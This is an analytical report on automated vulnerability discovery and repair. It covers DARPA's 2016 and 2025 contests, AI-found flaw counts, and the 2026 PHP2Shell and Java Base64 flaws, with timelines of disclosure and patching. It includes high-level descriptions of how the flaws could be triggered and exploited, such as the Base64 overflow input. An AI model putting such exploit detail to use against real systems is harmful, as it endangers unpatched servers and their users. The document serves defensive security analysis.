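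Some systems handled this very badly. At the last minute, one system's developers had removed the code for responding to the organisers' availability reports, so it kept patched programs in service even when their reported availability was zero. Another system restored a program's original version whenever availability dropped. But its programs shared a processor, so when one used too much computing time, the system sometimes removed good patches from the others. In round 27, Rubeus, which finished fourth overall, earned 744 points, while a machine that did nothing would have earned 2,800. If all 15 of its programs had been running normally, Rubeus would have earned at least 1,500 even if opponents had exploited every one, so most of the damage came from lost availability.

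The scoring also encouraged tricks that had little to do with repair. One team planted a fake flaw in most of its patched programs. It looked easy to exploit but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Another team's attacks ended in an infinite loop, which used up the victim's processor time after the attack had scored.

### How Mayhem decided

Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution together and passed results between them. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the program, and the fuzzer then found the flaw nearby. The 67% of flaws that Brumley credits to fuzzing therefore include some that fuzzing alone would have missed.

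To defend a program, Mayhem first generated tests that recorded how the original behaved. It then made a hardened version with general safeguards, which didn't require knowing of any particular flaw, and added specific checks wherever it had found a flaw. It replayed the tests on each version and measured the slowdown. If the slowdown exceeded 5%, keeping the flawed original could be better, unless somebody was attacking it.

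The remaining problem was guessing which programs opponents would exploit. Alex Rebert, who led the team, explains its approach in Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast episode from the company that built Mayhem. If Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, the other machines had probably found it too, so a patch was worth the downtime. A crash in one of Mayhem's own programs was a weaker warning, since the organisers' report didn't show whether the attacker could do more than crash it. The team used the same uncertainty against its rivals by sending them crashes that Mayhem couldn't turn into exploits, hoping they would waste a round on a patch.

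### The result, and the machine that did nothing

Mayhem won $2 million, Xandra $1 million and Mechanical Phish, from the team Shellphish, $750,000. The ranks in the table come from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), slides by a member of the Xandra team. The third column compares each score with the 258,500 points that fuzyll calculated a machine would have earned without submitting anything.

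| System | Final score | Compared with doing nothing | Security rank | Attack rank | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

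The winner was next to last in both attack and defence, but it did the least damage to its own programs. A machine that did nothing would have come third, though fuzyll concedes that this is a bit too generous to the idle machine. Some attacks may have failed only because every opponent had already patched the program, and those attacks would have worked against a machine that did nothing.

Another of Davidson's slides has a table of "Defensive Gains", in which five of the seven systems have a negative total. The total is the sum of two columns, one for programs that somebody exploited and one for programs that nobody did. The slide doesn't define the numbers, but they probably show how many points each system's patches gained or lost compared with leaving the originals in place. This would explain why every system has a gain on the exploited programs and a loss on the others, where a patch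 could only do harm.

The final scores mostly support this reading. If we subtract the idle machine's score and a system's defensive total from that system's final score, the remainder should come from its attacks. The remainders are largest for Mechanical Phish, Galactica and Rubeus, in that order, and these are also the top three in the attack ranking. But Jima's remainder is slightly negative, which attacks can't cause, so the fit isn't exact.

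On this reading, Mayhem gained about 8,400 points from defence and Xandra 1,600, while the other five lost between 10,000 and 25,000 each. A system could lose points on defence even if its patches stopped attacks. Mechanical Phish gained about 13,000 points by defending programs that somebody exploited, more than Mayhem did, but lost 25,000 on programs that nobody exploited. Its patches worked, but it installed too many of them or made the programs too slow.

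### Mayhem's breakdown and the match against people

Mayhem nearly lost its lead because it malfunctioned during the final. Its builders noticed that it had stopped sending traffic, although it normally sent some every round. The machine was sealed off, so they could check only its temperature and power consumption, which showed that it was still computing. According to fuzyll, Mayhem was taking too long to receive data and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds.

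The round-by-round scores suggest that Mayhem had stopped being useful even earlier. It gained nearly all of its lead over an idle machine in the first 30 rounds, and from round 38 on it never scored more in a round than an idle machine would have. It still won, partly because doing nothing was a good strategy. A company whose repair system fails this way may not notice until an attack succeeds.

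The next day, Mayhem entered the annual contest at the hacker convention DEF CON as the only machine among human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that anything better than last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. According to Brumley, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

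Brumley also mentored the winning team, so he saw how both sides worked. At one point, the people suspected a particular line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, because doing so depended on a very complicated state of the program. Mayhem calculated an exploit in a fraction of a second. But it could look only for the types of flaw its builders had programmed it to find, while people can invent new kinds of attack.

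Very little of this was machine learning. GrammaTech says that Xandra and at least three other systems used the fuzzer AFL, and Xandra added a symbolic execution engine. Its engineers solved many problems with ordinary code. For example, some programs gave each visitor a random value to send back, so replaying recorded traffic failed at the login. Xandra looked for text that both sides had sent in a recording, replaced it with the new value, and kept the result if it reached a new part of the program.

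### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the second contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. By then, language models had become good at reading code, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use their models. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Each could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget.

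*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) is the most thorough published study of the contest. It is based on the systems' code, the organisers' database and discussions with all the teams. Many of its authors belong to Team Atlanta, which won, but the study also describes that team's failures.

The final used 53 challenges derived from real projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and medical imaging software. Only 48 counted, and these drew on 24 projects of between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code. Most of the flaws were new but modelled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't have seen the answers in training. The tasks copied situations that developers already know.

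1. A project releases a new version, and the system searches all of its code.
2. Somebody changes a project, and the system searches for flaws in the change.
3. A static analyser reports a problem, and the system judges whether it is real.
4. The system combines its proofs, patches and judgements into one report per flaw.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a judgement about an analyser's report up to 1. Any of these lost up to half its value if it came late. Correctly linking the results for one flaw earned up to 7 more points, but a wrong link could subtract 7. The organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time a result would save or waste.

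They also reduced a team's points on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. With half of them right, the reduction was 6%, and with 40% right, it was 13%. These figures fit the formula

reduction = (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. At r = 0.9 the reduction is only 0.01%, so an occasional mistake cost almost nothing. In 2016, a bad patch had cost the machine that installed it points in every round. In 2025, the main cost was lower accuracy, which stands for the time a maintainer would spend reading and rejecting the patch.

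### 77% or 86%

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Reports from the time of the final give success rates of 77% and 61%, because the organisers initially counted 70 planted flaws. They later corrected the count to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) contains the correction. In one place it describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

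In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. By the final, the systems and language models had improved, but the rules had also changed. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a patch only if it had produced its own proof of vulnerability. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

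All these figures combine the results of seven systems. A flaw counts as patched if any one of them fixed it, so anyone running a single system should expect fewer fixes.

DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task and an average time of 45 minutes to submit a patch. A task could end without a successful repair, so the $152 is not the price of one, though people sometimes quote it that way. DARPA compares it with the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison favours the machines, because companies pay only for valid reports. The $152 presumably also excludes the two years spent building the systems. Still, 45 minutes is very fast for a patch to unfamiliar code.

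### Full disks and lost points

| Team | System | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in the final scores to whether the systems kept running, so the scores don't show which system was best at finding and repairing flaws. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive in the first half and then nearly stopped scoring. The most likely cause is Wireshark, whose 47 *harnesses* (small programs that feed inputs to one part of a project) took up almost 21 gigabytes each once compiled, about a terabyte in total. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory, and the system produced more than 1,200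 proofs for a single flaw. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a mistake in the code that submitted patches. Even the winner failed to work on any of the challenges from one Java project.

Buttercup took second place ahead of RoboDuck because it lost fewer points for wrong submissions. Before that deduction, RoboDuck had 227 points and Buttercup had 220, but RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points and Buttercup only 0.6.

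The systems took quite different approaches. Atlantis combined several independent search methods and eight repair agents, so it could still succeed when one failed. Buttercup used cheaper language models, each for a small, well-defined step. Its maker, Trail of Bits, had missed the 2016 final but came second this time. FuzzingBrain's small team used AI to write more than 90% of its code. The results don't show which approach is best, because a low score may come from a method that doesn't work or from a technical fault such as a full disk.

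Zhang and colleagues ran some simple methods on all 63 flaws without the pressure of a contest. They concluded that a system that applied these methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

### What fuzzing still found

One of the simple methods was ordinary fuzzing with no language model. The researchers ran it three times on 16 processor cores, for up to six hours per harness each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Java inputs often must follow complicated formats such as XML, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing it.

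The contest systems found 54 flaws, 22 of which this fuzzing had missed. The other 32 could be found with a method that predates language models. Of the 22, 15 were in challenges that focused on a recent change to the code. A language model can read the changed lines, work out what looks wrong and write an input to trigger the flaw. Language models also helped when a program first decompressed or decoded its input, because the random changes that fuzzing makes to compressed data usually just corrupt it.

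In other cases, language models were not enough. Only data with AES encryption and another layer of encoding could reach one flaw in curl, and the models made mistakes at some step. In a Java library for PDF files, a fault that made the program hang kept stopping the fuzzers before they reached the flaws behind it. No team had its system patch that fault temporarily so the search could continue.

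The systems also discarded some correct results. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems tested a correct proof only once, detected no crash and discarded it.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple repair agents the proof and the crash report for each flaw. One was Claude Code, with a model that the teams could have used in the contest. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced a patch that built correctly, stopped the proof from working and passed the functional tests. Two experts examined each patch and found 20 of the 53 wrong, which lowered the agent's success rate from 84% to 52%. The other agent did worse, with 26 wrong patches out of 57.

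Many of the mistakes resemble those in PatchBench, which later tested newer models. Several programs had an infinite loop, which the agents stopped after a fixed number of steps without correcting the condition that should have ended it. One patch for an image library prevented the crash but gave some edges in the picture the wrong colours. Another removed a line that freed memory, which stopped the crash but made the program slowly use up its memory.

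The better contest systems checked their patches before submitting them and were more accurate. Between 16% and 21% of the patches that Atlantis and Buttercup submitted were wrong. (These are shares of all submitted patches, not of the 43 that succeeded.) All of Artiphishell's submitted patches were correct, probably in part because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted only a few patches. Only 32% of RoboDuck's patches and 23% of FuzzingBrain's were correct, mostly because they submitted large numbers of invalid patches for one or two challenges.

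The accurate systems tended to test a patch against several different proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a language model review the patch. These checks need no human, and they seem to have roughly halved the error rate compared with the simple agents. But a maintainer who received patches from one of the two leading systems could still expect about one in five or six to be wrong, without knowing which.

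Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched by both the contest systems and the simple agents. Four of these were infinite loops. The repair methods depended heavily on crash traces, but a program that hangs leaves little information about where the mistake is.

But some systems repaired flaws they had no proof of. The network tool shadowsocks contained the same mistake in five places within one large function, and three systems fixed places where they had never managed to trigger a crash. Human reviewers often do the same when they notice a pattern.

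### Real flaws, during and after the final

Because the challenges used real projects, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 such flaws and 11 patches right after the final. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 issues that outside specialists could reproduce. Woeste works for OSTIF, which helped report the flaws to the projects. The counts come from different stages of checking, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

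Some of the 27 were not security problems. The Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Office documents, warns users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a document, so it doesn't count a file that only causes an error as a vulnerability. One problem was already known but not yet fixed. The systems had found real faults, but they hadn't checked each project's definition of a vulnerability, which is usually in its documentation.

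After the contest, several teams used their systems on other software, and Woeste gives these results.

| Team | Flaws found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed by maintainers, 36 fixed |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed with fixes in progress |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 in other software | Not stated |

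These results are better evidence of practical use than the contest scores, since nobody planted the flaws and the maintainers had no reason to be lenient. But the list leaves out reports that turned out to be wrong and how much human work went into each one. People were also back in the loop in this follow-on work. OSTIF and the Open Source Security Foundation, which now hosts two of the tools, want people to check reports and proposed patches before they reach a maintainer.

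### What a contest can measure

A contest can measure how many flaws a system misses. When someone scans ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws it contains, so finding a hundred could mean finding nearly all of them or a small fraction. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers knew of 63 flaws, so they could tell that the seven systems together had missed nine. They could also give every team the same software, time and budget.

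This advantage depends on a lot of preparation by people. In 2016, each program's author had to supply working exploits and software that generated thousands of test cases with the correct responses. Few real projects have anything comparable, which makes it harder for a system to measure what its patch has broken. In 2025, the systems relied on harnesses that people had written, and the organisers excluded the five challenges without harnesses from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and coping with unfamiliar build systems among the tasks for a future contest.

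The systems also ran on large groups of rented computers, which cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source projects have no money for security. The source code of all the systems is meant to be public, but software designed for a cluster is hard for a volunteer to run on a single machine.

The AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers, so it couldn't test whether a patch would arrive before an attack. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge did have attackers, but each machine faced only six others with similar methods, on an operating system used only for the contest. Its machines could also install patches without human approval, and they lost only points if a patch broke the program. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers scored the patches, but outside a contest a maintainer would have to decide whether to accept each patch and when to release it.

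## Getting fixes accepted, released and installed before attackers use the flaw

On 7 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, published a fix for a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server. The American credit agency Equifax used Struts for a website where people could dispute entries in their credit files. Its security team told staff to install the fix within 48 hours and scanned the company's systems for the flaw a week later, but the scan missed that website. Attackers got in through the flaw in mid-May. Equifax noticed them at the end of July, after they had copied personal data on about 147 million people.

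No tool for writing patches could have prevented the breach at Equifax, because the Struts patch was already two months old when the break-in began. Equifax had lost track of where it was running Struts. The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest did not have this problem, because each ran a known set of programs and could replace any of them within minutes.

### From a private report to a protected machine

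The finder of a flaw usually reports it privately, by email or through a web form. The maintainer then does the triage, which means reproducing the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. The advice in the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) is to stay calm, because nothing bad has happened yet and the maintainer decides what to do next. (PHP is a programming language for websites, and the foundation pays developers to maintain it.)

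Triage takes more time than it used to. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a team in May to help projects with triage, because AI tools were producing credible findings along with a great many low-effort reports. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a member of that team says they mostly wrote reproducers, small inputs or programs that trigger the problem. The maintainers decided which findings were security issues and when to publish them.

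If the flaw is real, everyone who knows about it agrees to an embargo, which means keeping it secret until a set date. By convention, the finder publishes 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. In the meantime, the maintainer writes or reviews a patch and gives it to the makers of Linux distributions so that they can have their own updates ready on that date. No law enforces an embargo, and according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, it works only because the participants want it to.

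On the agreed date, the project releases a new version with a description of the flaw. Everyone who runs the software then has to hear about the release, find where they have it installed, test the update and install it. Even then, the old version may still be running. PHP runs several copies of itself to answer requests, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) tells administrators to restart all of them after an update and confirm that the new version is answering.

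### 37,966 candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic's public page on the flaws its models find in open-source software shows roughly where findings get stuck. The table compares the company's figures for 2 November 2026 with those it gave on 22 May. The number of candidates in May comes from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on a project in which about 50 partner organisations use the company's Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software.

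| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

There are 164 days between the two dates, so the average rates are

(5,087 − 1,596) / 164 ≈ 21 reports a day

(629 − 97) / 164 ≈ 3 patches a day

The number of reports without a known patch therefore grew by about 18 a day.

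This doesn't tell us what share of the flaws will eventually get a fix. If the reports arrived at a steady rate, about 1,900 of the 5,087 were less than 90 days old on 2 November and still within the usual disclosure period. Anthropic's count of patched flaws is probably too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for the fix itself. But it counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

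Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that can't be true of everything it reports. At a steady 21 new reports a day, an average wait of 14 days would leave about 300 open at any time (21 × 14), yet on 2 November about 4,460 had no known patch. Less serious flaws presumably wait longer. An average over finished patches also leaves out flaws still waiting, so it makes patching look faster than it is.

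Findings also pile up before maintainers hear of them. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Somebody else had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

### Doubts about the figures

Schneier (2026) thought it odd in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

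Anthropic offers one way to check its claims later. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a *hash*, a fingerprint that software calculates from the text of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This can show that Anthropic had the finding by the date it published the hash, but not that the flaw was dangerous.

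Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared this list of hashes with the project's headline figures when it was almost five months old. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but the list had only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and some of the mismatch may come from slow bookkeeping, since Anthropic had updated the list only twice. But an outsider couldn't reconcile the figures, which was Schneier's complaint.

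A less suspicious explanation for the shortage of patches is that maintainers needed more time. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so that they could design patches. By November, there were more than six times as many known patches as when Schneier wrote, so the figure was low partly because he wrote early.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer or coordinate with strangers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service for businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic also reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. These are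 Anthropic's claims about its own customers and partners, and they are good evidence that large vendors are releasing more patches but weaker evidence that they are patching each flaw sooner.

### Why the defenders might win in the end

Schneier's 2019 argument that automated tools will eventually favour defenders depends on when the tools are run. Once software is in use, attackers and defenders can run the same tool on it and find the same flaw. The attacker can use the flaw at once, while the defender has to write a patch and get it installed, or find a way to block the attack at the network level. Before release, only the developer has the software, so the developer can find and fix the flaw before anyone else can use it.

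Developers could already do this by hand, but Schneier thinks the market doesn't reward the expense and delay. A cheap tool built into the compiler would change that, but only for new software, so he expected a dangerous period first.

For a single machine, the danger can be written as

exposure = day the fix takes effect − day attackers have a working exploit

if the result is positive. AI can bring both days forward. Attackers gain if it speeds up exploits more than it speeds up the whole path from report to installation, and so far it has done much more for the first steps of that path than for the last.

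Schneier himself raised the problem that many connected devices can't be patched. Such a device stays exposed until its owner disconnects or replaces it, so the dangerous period could last as long as the old equipment does.

A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program (diffing). In the server's copying routine, the only difference would be a new comparison between a number and the length of a text, from which the attacker could work out that they should try a number that is too large. According to Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, attackers routinely do this within hours of a release. They can also learn from a network filter that blocks the attack, by sending variations and seeing which ones get through. The mechanism is real, though Fastly had a commercial interest, since it was criticising another provider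 for switching on such a filter early.

Diffing makes the transition more dangerous, but Schneier's prediction about the long run could still hold, because if a developer fixes a flaw before the first release, attackers have no older public version to compare.

### How fast attackers are

Attackers exploited more *zero-days* (flaws exploited before a fix is available) in 2026 than in 2025, though the increase was smaller than one might expect. AI Central (2026), a newsletter, cites Google researchers who counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August. The newsletter also describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

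These figures are second-hand, and they can't include attacks that go unnoticed. The BeyondTrust case is one flaw, so it is weak evidence of the typical delay.

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) gives an average of about 4,000 new entries a month in the US national vulnerability database for 2025, and more than 17,000 in each of October and November 2026. Published flaws roughly quadrupled, while detected zero-day attacks rose by less than half. This suggests that most of the extra flaws are being found by people who report them. But every published flaw needs a fix, and attackers can keep trying the flaw on anyone who hasn't installed it.

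### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 71% of websites, so a flaw in the language itself can affect most websites. In October 2026, the PHP project fixed two such flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell. They could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in.

The first concerned PHP's memory limit, which stops any request that uses too much memory. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP's internal records of it were incomplete, and the clean-up code treated the leftover values as valid. An attacker could carefully design a request that used this to run their own code.

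The PHP project had known about part of the problem for two years. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that a developer noticed signs of it in 2024 while working through the results of a security audit. Nobody could show a way to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to extensions. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled. The project has since called this an organisational failure.

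The flaw became urgent because AI made it possible to exploit. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes the cloud security company Wiz, which judged that the exploit needed a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage. But in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), the consultant Daniel Card says a person at Calif, the security start-up that reported the flaws, decided where the model should look.

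| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI reports the same underlying flaw independently on the same day |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to exploit it |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack |
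| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | The American cybersecurity agency CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaws |

The release came 71 days after Calif's report, although the project made the fix its top priority on the first day. That is well within the usual 90 days, but it was a long time to keep the flaw secret, given that three teams had reported it within two weeks. An attacker with similar models could have found it too.

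The embargo broke down in its last two days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation criticized Chainguard for releasing the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by saying that he had first spoken to several other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, not only to customers. His defense had some merit because the attack video was already circulating, but users who depended on other suppliers had no fix yet.

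It is unclear whether anyone broke into a system before the fix. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws. In Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), the foundation's director says there were no reports of exploitation before the release. These accounts could both be right, since an attempt on a decoy isn't a successful break-in.

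### Who installed the PHP fix

IPinfo followed 87,865 websites that ran a supported version of PHP and had not installed the fix by 22 October. It compared networks whose operators update PHP for their customers against cloud networks where website owners update their own servers.

| Share of sites with the fix | Two days after release | Two weeks after release |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
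| The owner updates PHP | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Assuming sites updated at a steady rate between the two dates, the average site in the first group went without the fix for about half a day of those 12 days, and the average site in the second group for almost ten. The patch was the same for both, so the difference came from who was responsible for installing it. The study leaves out owners who updated on the first day, so cloud customers as a whole probably did better than the table suggests. IPinfo also relied on the version number each site reports, and some Linux distributions install a fix without changing that number.

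Many owners of PHP services had no finished update to install. Censys, which scans the internet, could read the version of about 43 million PHP services. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026), about 24 million of them ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the project no longer publishes releases. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) offered source code patches for three of the old versions, but owners had to build PHP from source to use them. A finished update was available for only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services.

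Updating slowed within days. About 4.3 million services switched to a fixed version on both 22 and 23 October, but only about 346,000 did in the 24 hours before the morning of 26 October. More than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable on 19 November, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

Some organisations took their websites offline instead of risking an attack. They included London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and the Australian agency whose website carried the official advice about the flaws.

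### What attackers did with the time

The mass break-ins many people feared did not follow. By 26 October, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. One researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy. Three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, despite millions of attempts.

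Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaws to install backdoors and, in some cases, destructive software on Check Point security gateways. Other attackers broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Cybernews also reports that hackers with suspected links to China got into a network affiliated with the US government. Owners of gateways and firewalls may not know that their equipment contains PHP.

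Most vulnerable servers seem to have escaped because the exploit was hard to use, not because their owners installed the fix in time. An attack that works on a test server may fail on one with different settings or heavier traffic. This protection may not last. According to an executive at another security company, cited by SC Media, Trail of Bits has an unpublished exploit that its chief executive says works on ordinary production servers. If somebody publishes or reconstructs such an exploit, unpatched servers will be in much more danger than they were in October.

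The case also includes a small example of the future Schneier described. PHP 8.6 was still in testing, with release planned for 19 November. The developers added the fix to a release candidate, a near-final test version, so the final release could come out without either flaw. Researchers will probably find others in it, since the project fixed another 18 in its older versions the same day.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

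The security startup Calif took about an hour to find a flaw in Java and two more to build the first working exploit, and paid less than $200 for the AI it used. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) describes how Calif's researcher Quang Luong directed OpenAI's agent Codex at complex parts of OpenJDK, the code behind most versions of Java. Most of the early findings were useless, but after about 20 minutes of further prompting, the agent pointed to the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

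The error resembles the one in the server's copying routine, except that Java wrote too much data instead of reading too much. Java uses special processor instructions to decode Base64 faster, and the code that uses them miscalculated a length. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026), 64 letter "A"s and an equals sign made Java write 64 bytes into a space that might hold only 50. Calif used this error to take over several widely used business programs without logging in.

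Financial Express' *Oracle Java faces cyber attack risk* reports that Calif told Oracle about the flaw in October, and Oracle released the fix on 17 November. The fix therefore took at least 17 days, over 100 times as long as finding and exploiting the flaw. Oracle had reason to take time, because it had to test a change to software that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. In the meantime, Calif warned governments and large vendors, according to Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, and the embargo held better than PHP's had.

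On the day of the release, nobody had reported an attack. No single exploit works against every program, because an attacker has to find a way to get the text to the decoder in each program and then arrange that program's memory. Calif published only an input that demonstrates the error and kept its exploits for particular products secret. But the fix is public, so attackers can study it, and AI may help them with the remaining work as it helped Calif.

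CISA told organisations to also look for copies of Java inside other vendors' programs and appliances. A company can't update software it doesn't know it has, which was the problem at Equifax. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

### What would shorten each delay

Paying maintainers would help most at the start, with triage and with deciding how to fix a flaw. This would mean paying regular salaries for work that companies now get free. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. It says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the October fix. Since July, it had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Money would not have been enough in 2024, when the developers knew about the problem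 but couldn't agree on a solution. The project now wants to pass such disagreements to its leadership sooner.

Finders can also save maintainers time by sending a good patch with every report. Claude Security already proposes fixes to its customers. But many machine-written patches pass the tests and are still wrong, so the maintainer has to review the patch as well as the report. If the finder hasn't tested the patch thoroughly, reviewing it can take longer than writing a fix from scratch.

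The best evidence on installation favours automatic updates, whether the software or a hosting company makes them. These updates reached almost every managed PHP site within two days, without any work by the owner. But owners give up some control, and customers on shared hosting had to wait until their provider acted. An update can also break a working system. The US Director of National Intelligence said that patching kept some National Security Agency systems from coming back up during an outage of several days in November 2026. Oracle updates some databases a week before others, which makes a bad patch easier to catch but leaves the second group exposed for longer. Automatic updates also don't help versions that nobody maintains any more, so a vendor that sells long-lived equipment would have to pay for years of support.

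Memory-safe languages prevent some flaws by automatically checking limits, so a program can't read or write past the end of its data. But rewriting old C code in one of these languages takes years for a large project and can introduce new mistakes. The benefit also varies by project. It would have been modest in curl, because most of the flaws confirmed there in 2026 were of other kinds.

Programs written in PHP or Java already have this protection, but the software that runs them may not. PHP itself is written in C, and the Java flaw was in processor instructions that programmers had written by hand to speed up decoding. Administrators who can't install the Java fix immediately can turn off those instructions with a setting. Java then uses its ordinary decoder, which is slower but checks the limits.

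## When the system to be repaired is the AI itself

PHP and Java are ordinary programs, so their developers could fix them by changing lines of code. An AI system also contains ordinary code, but most of its behaviour comes from learned weights. "AI that patches itself" can therefore mean an AI that repairs the ordinary software that runs it, rewrites its own tools and instructions, or corrects faulty behaviour stored in its weights.

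### The software around the model

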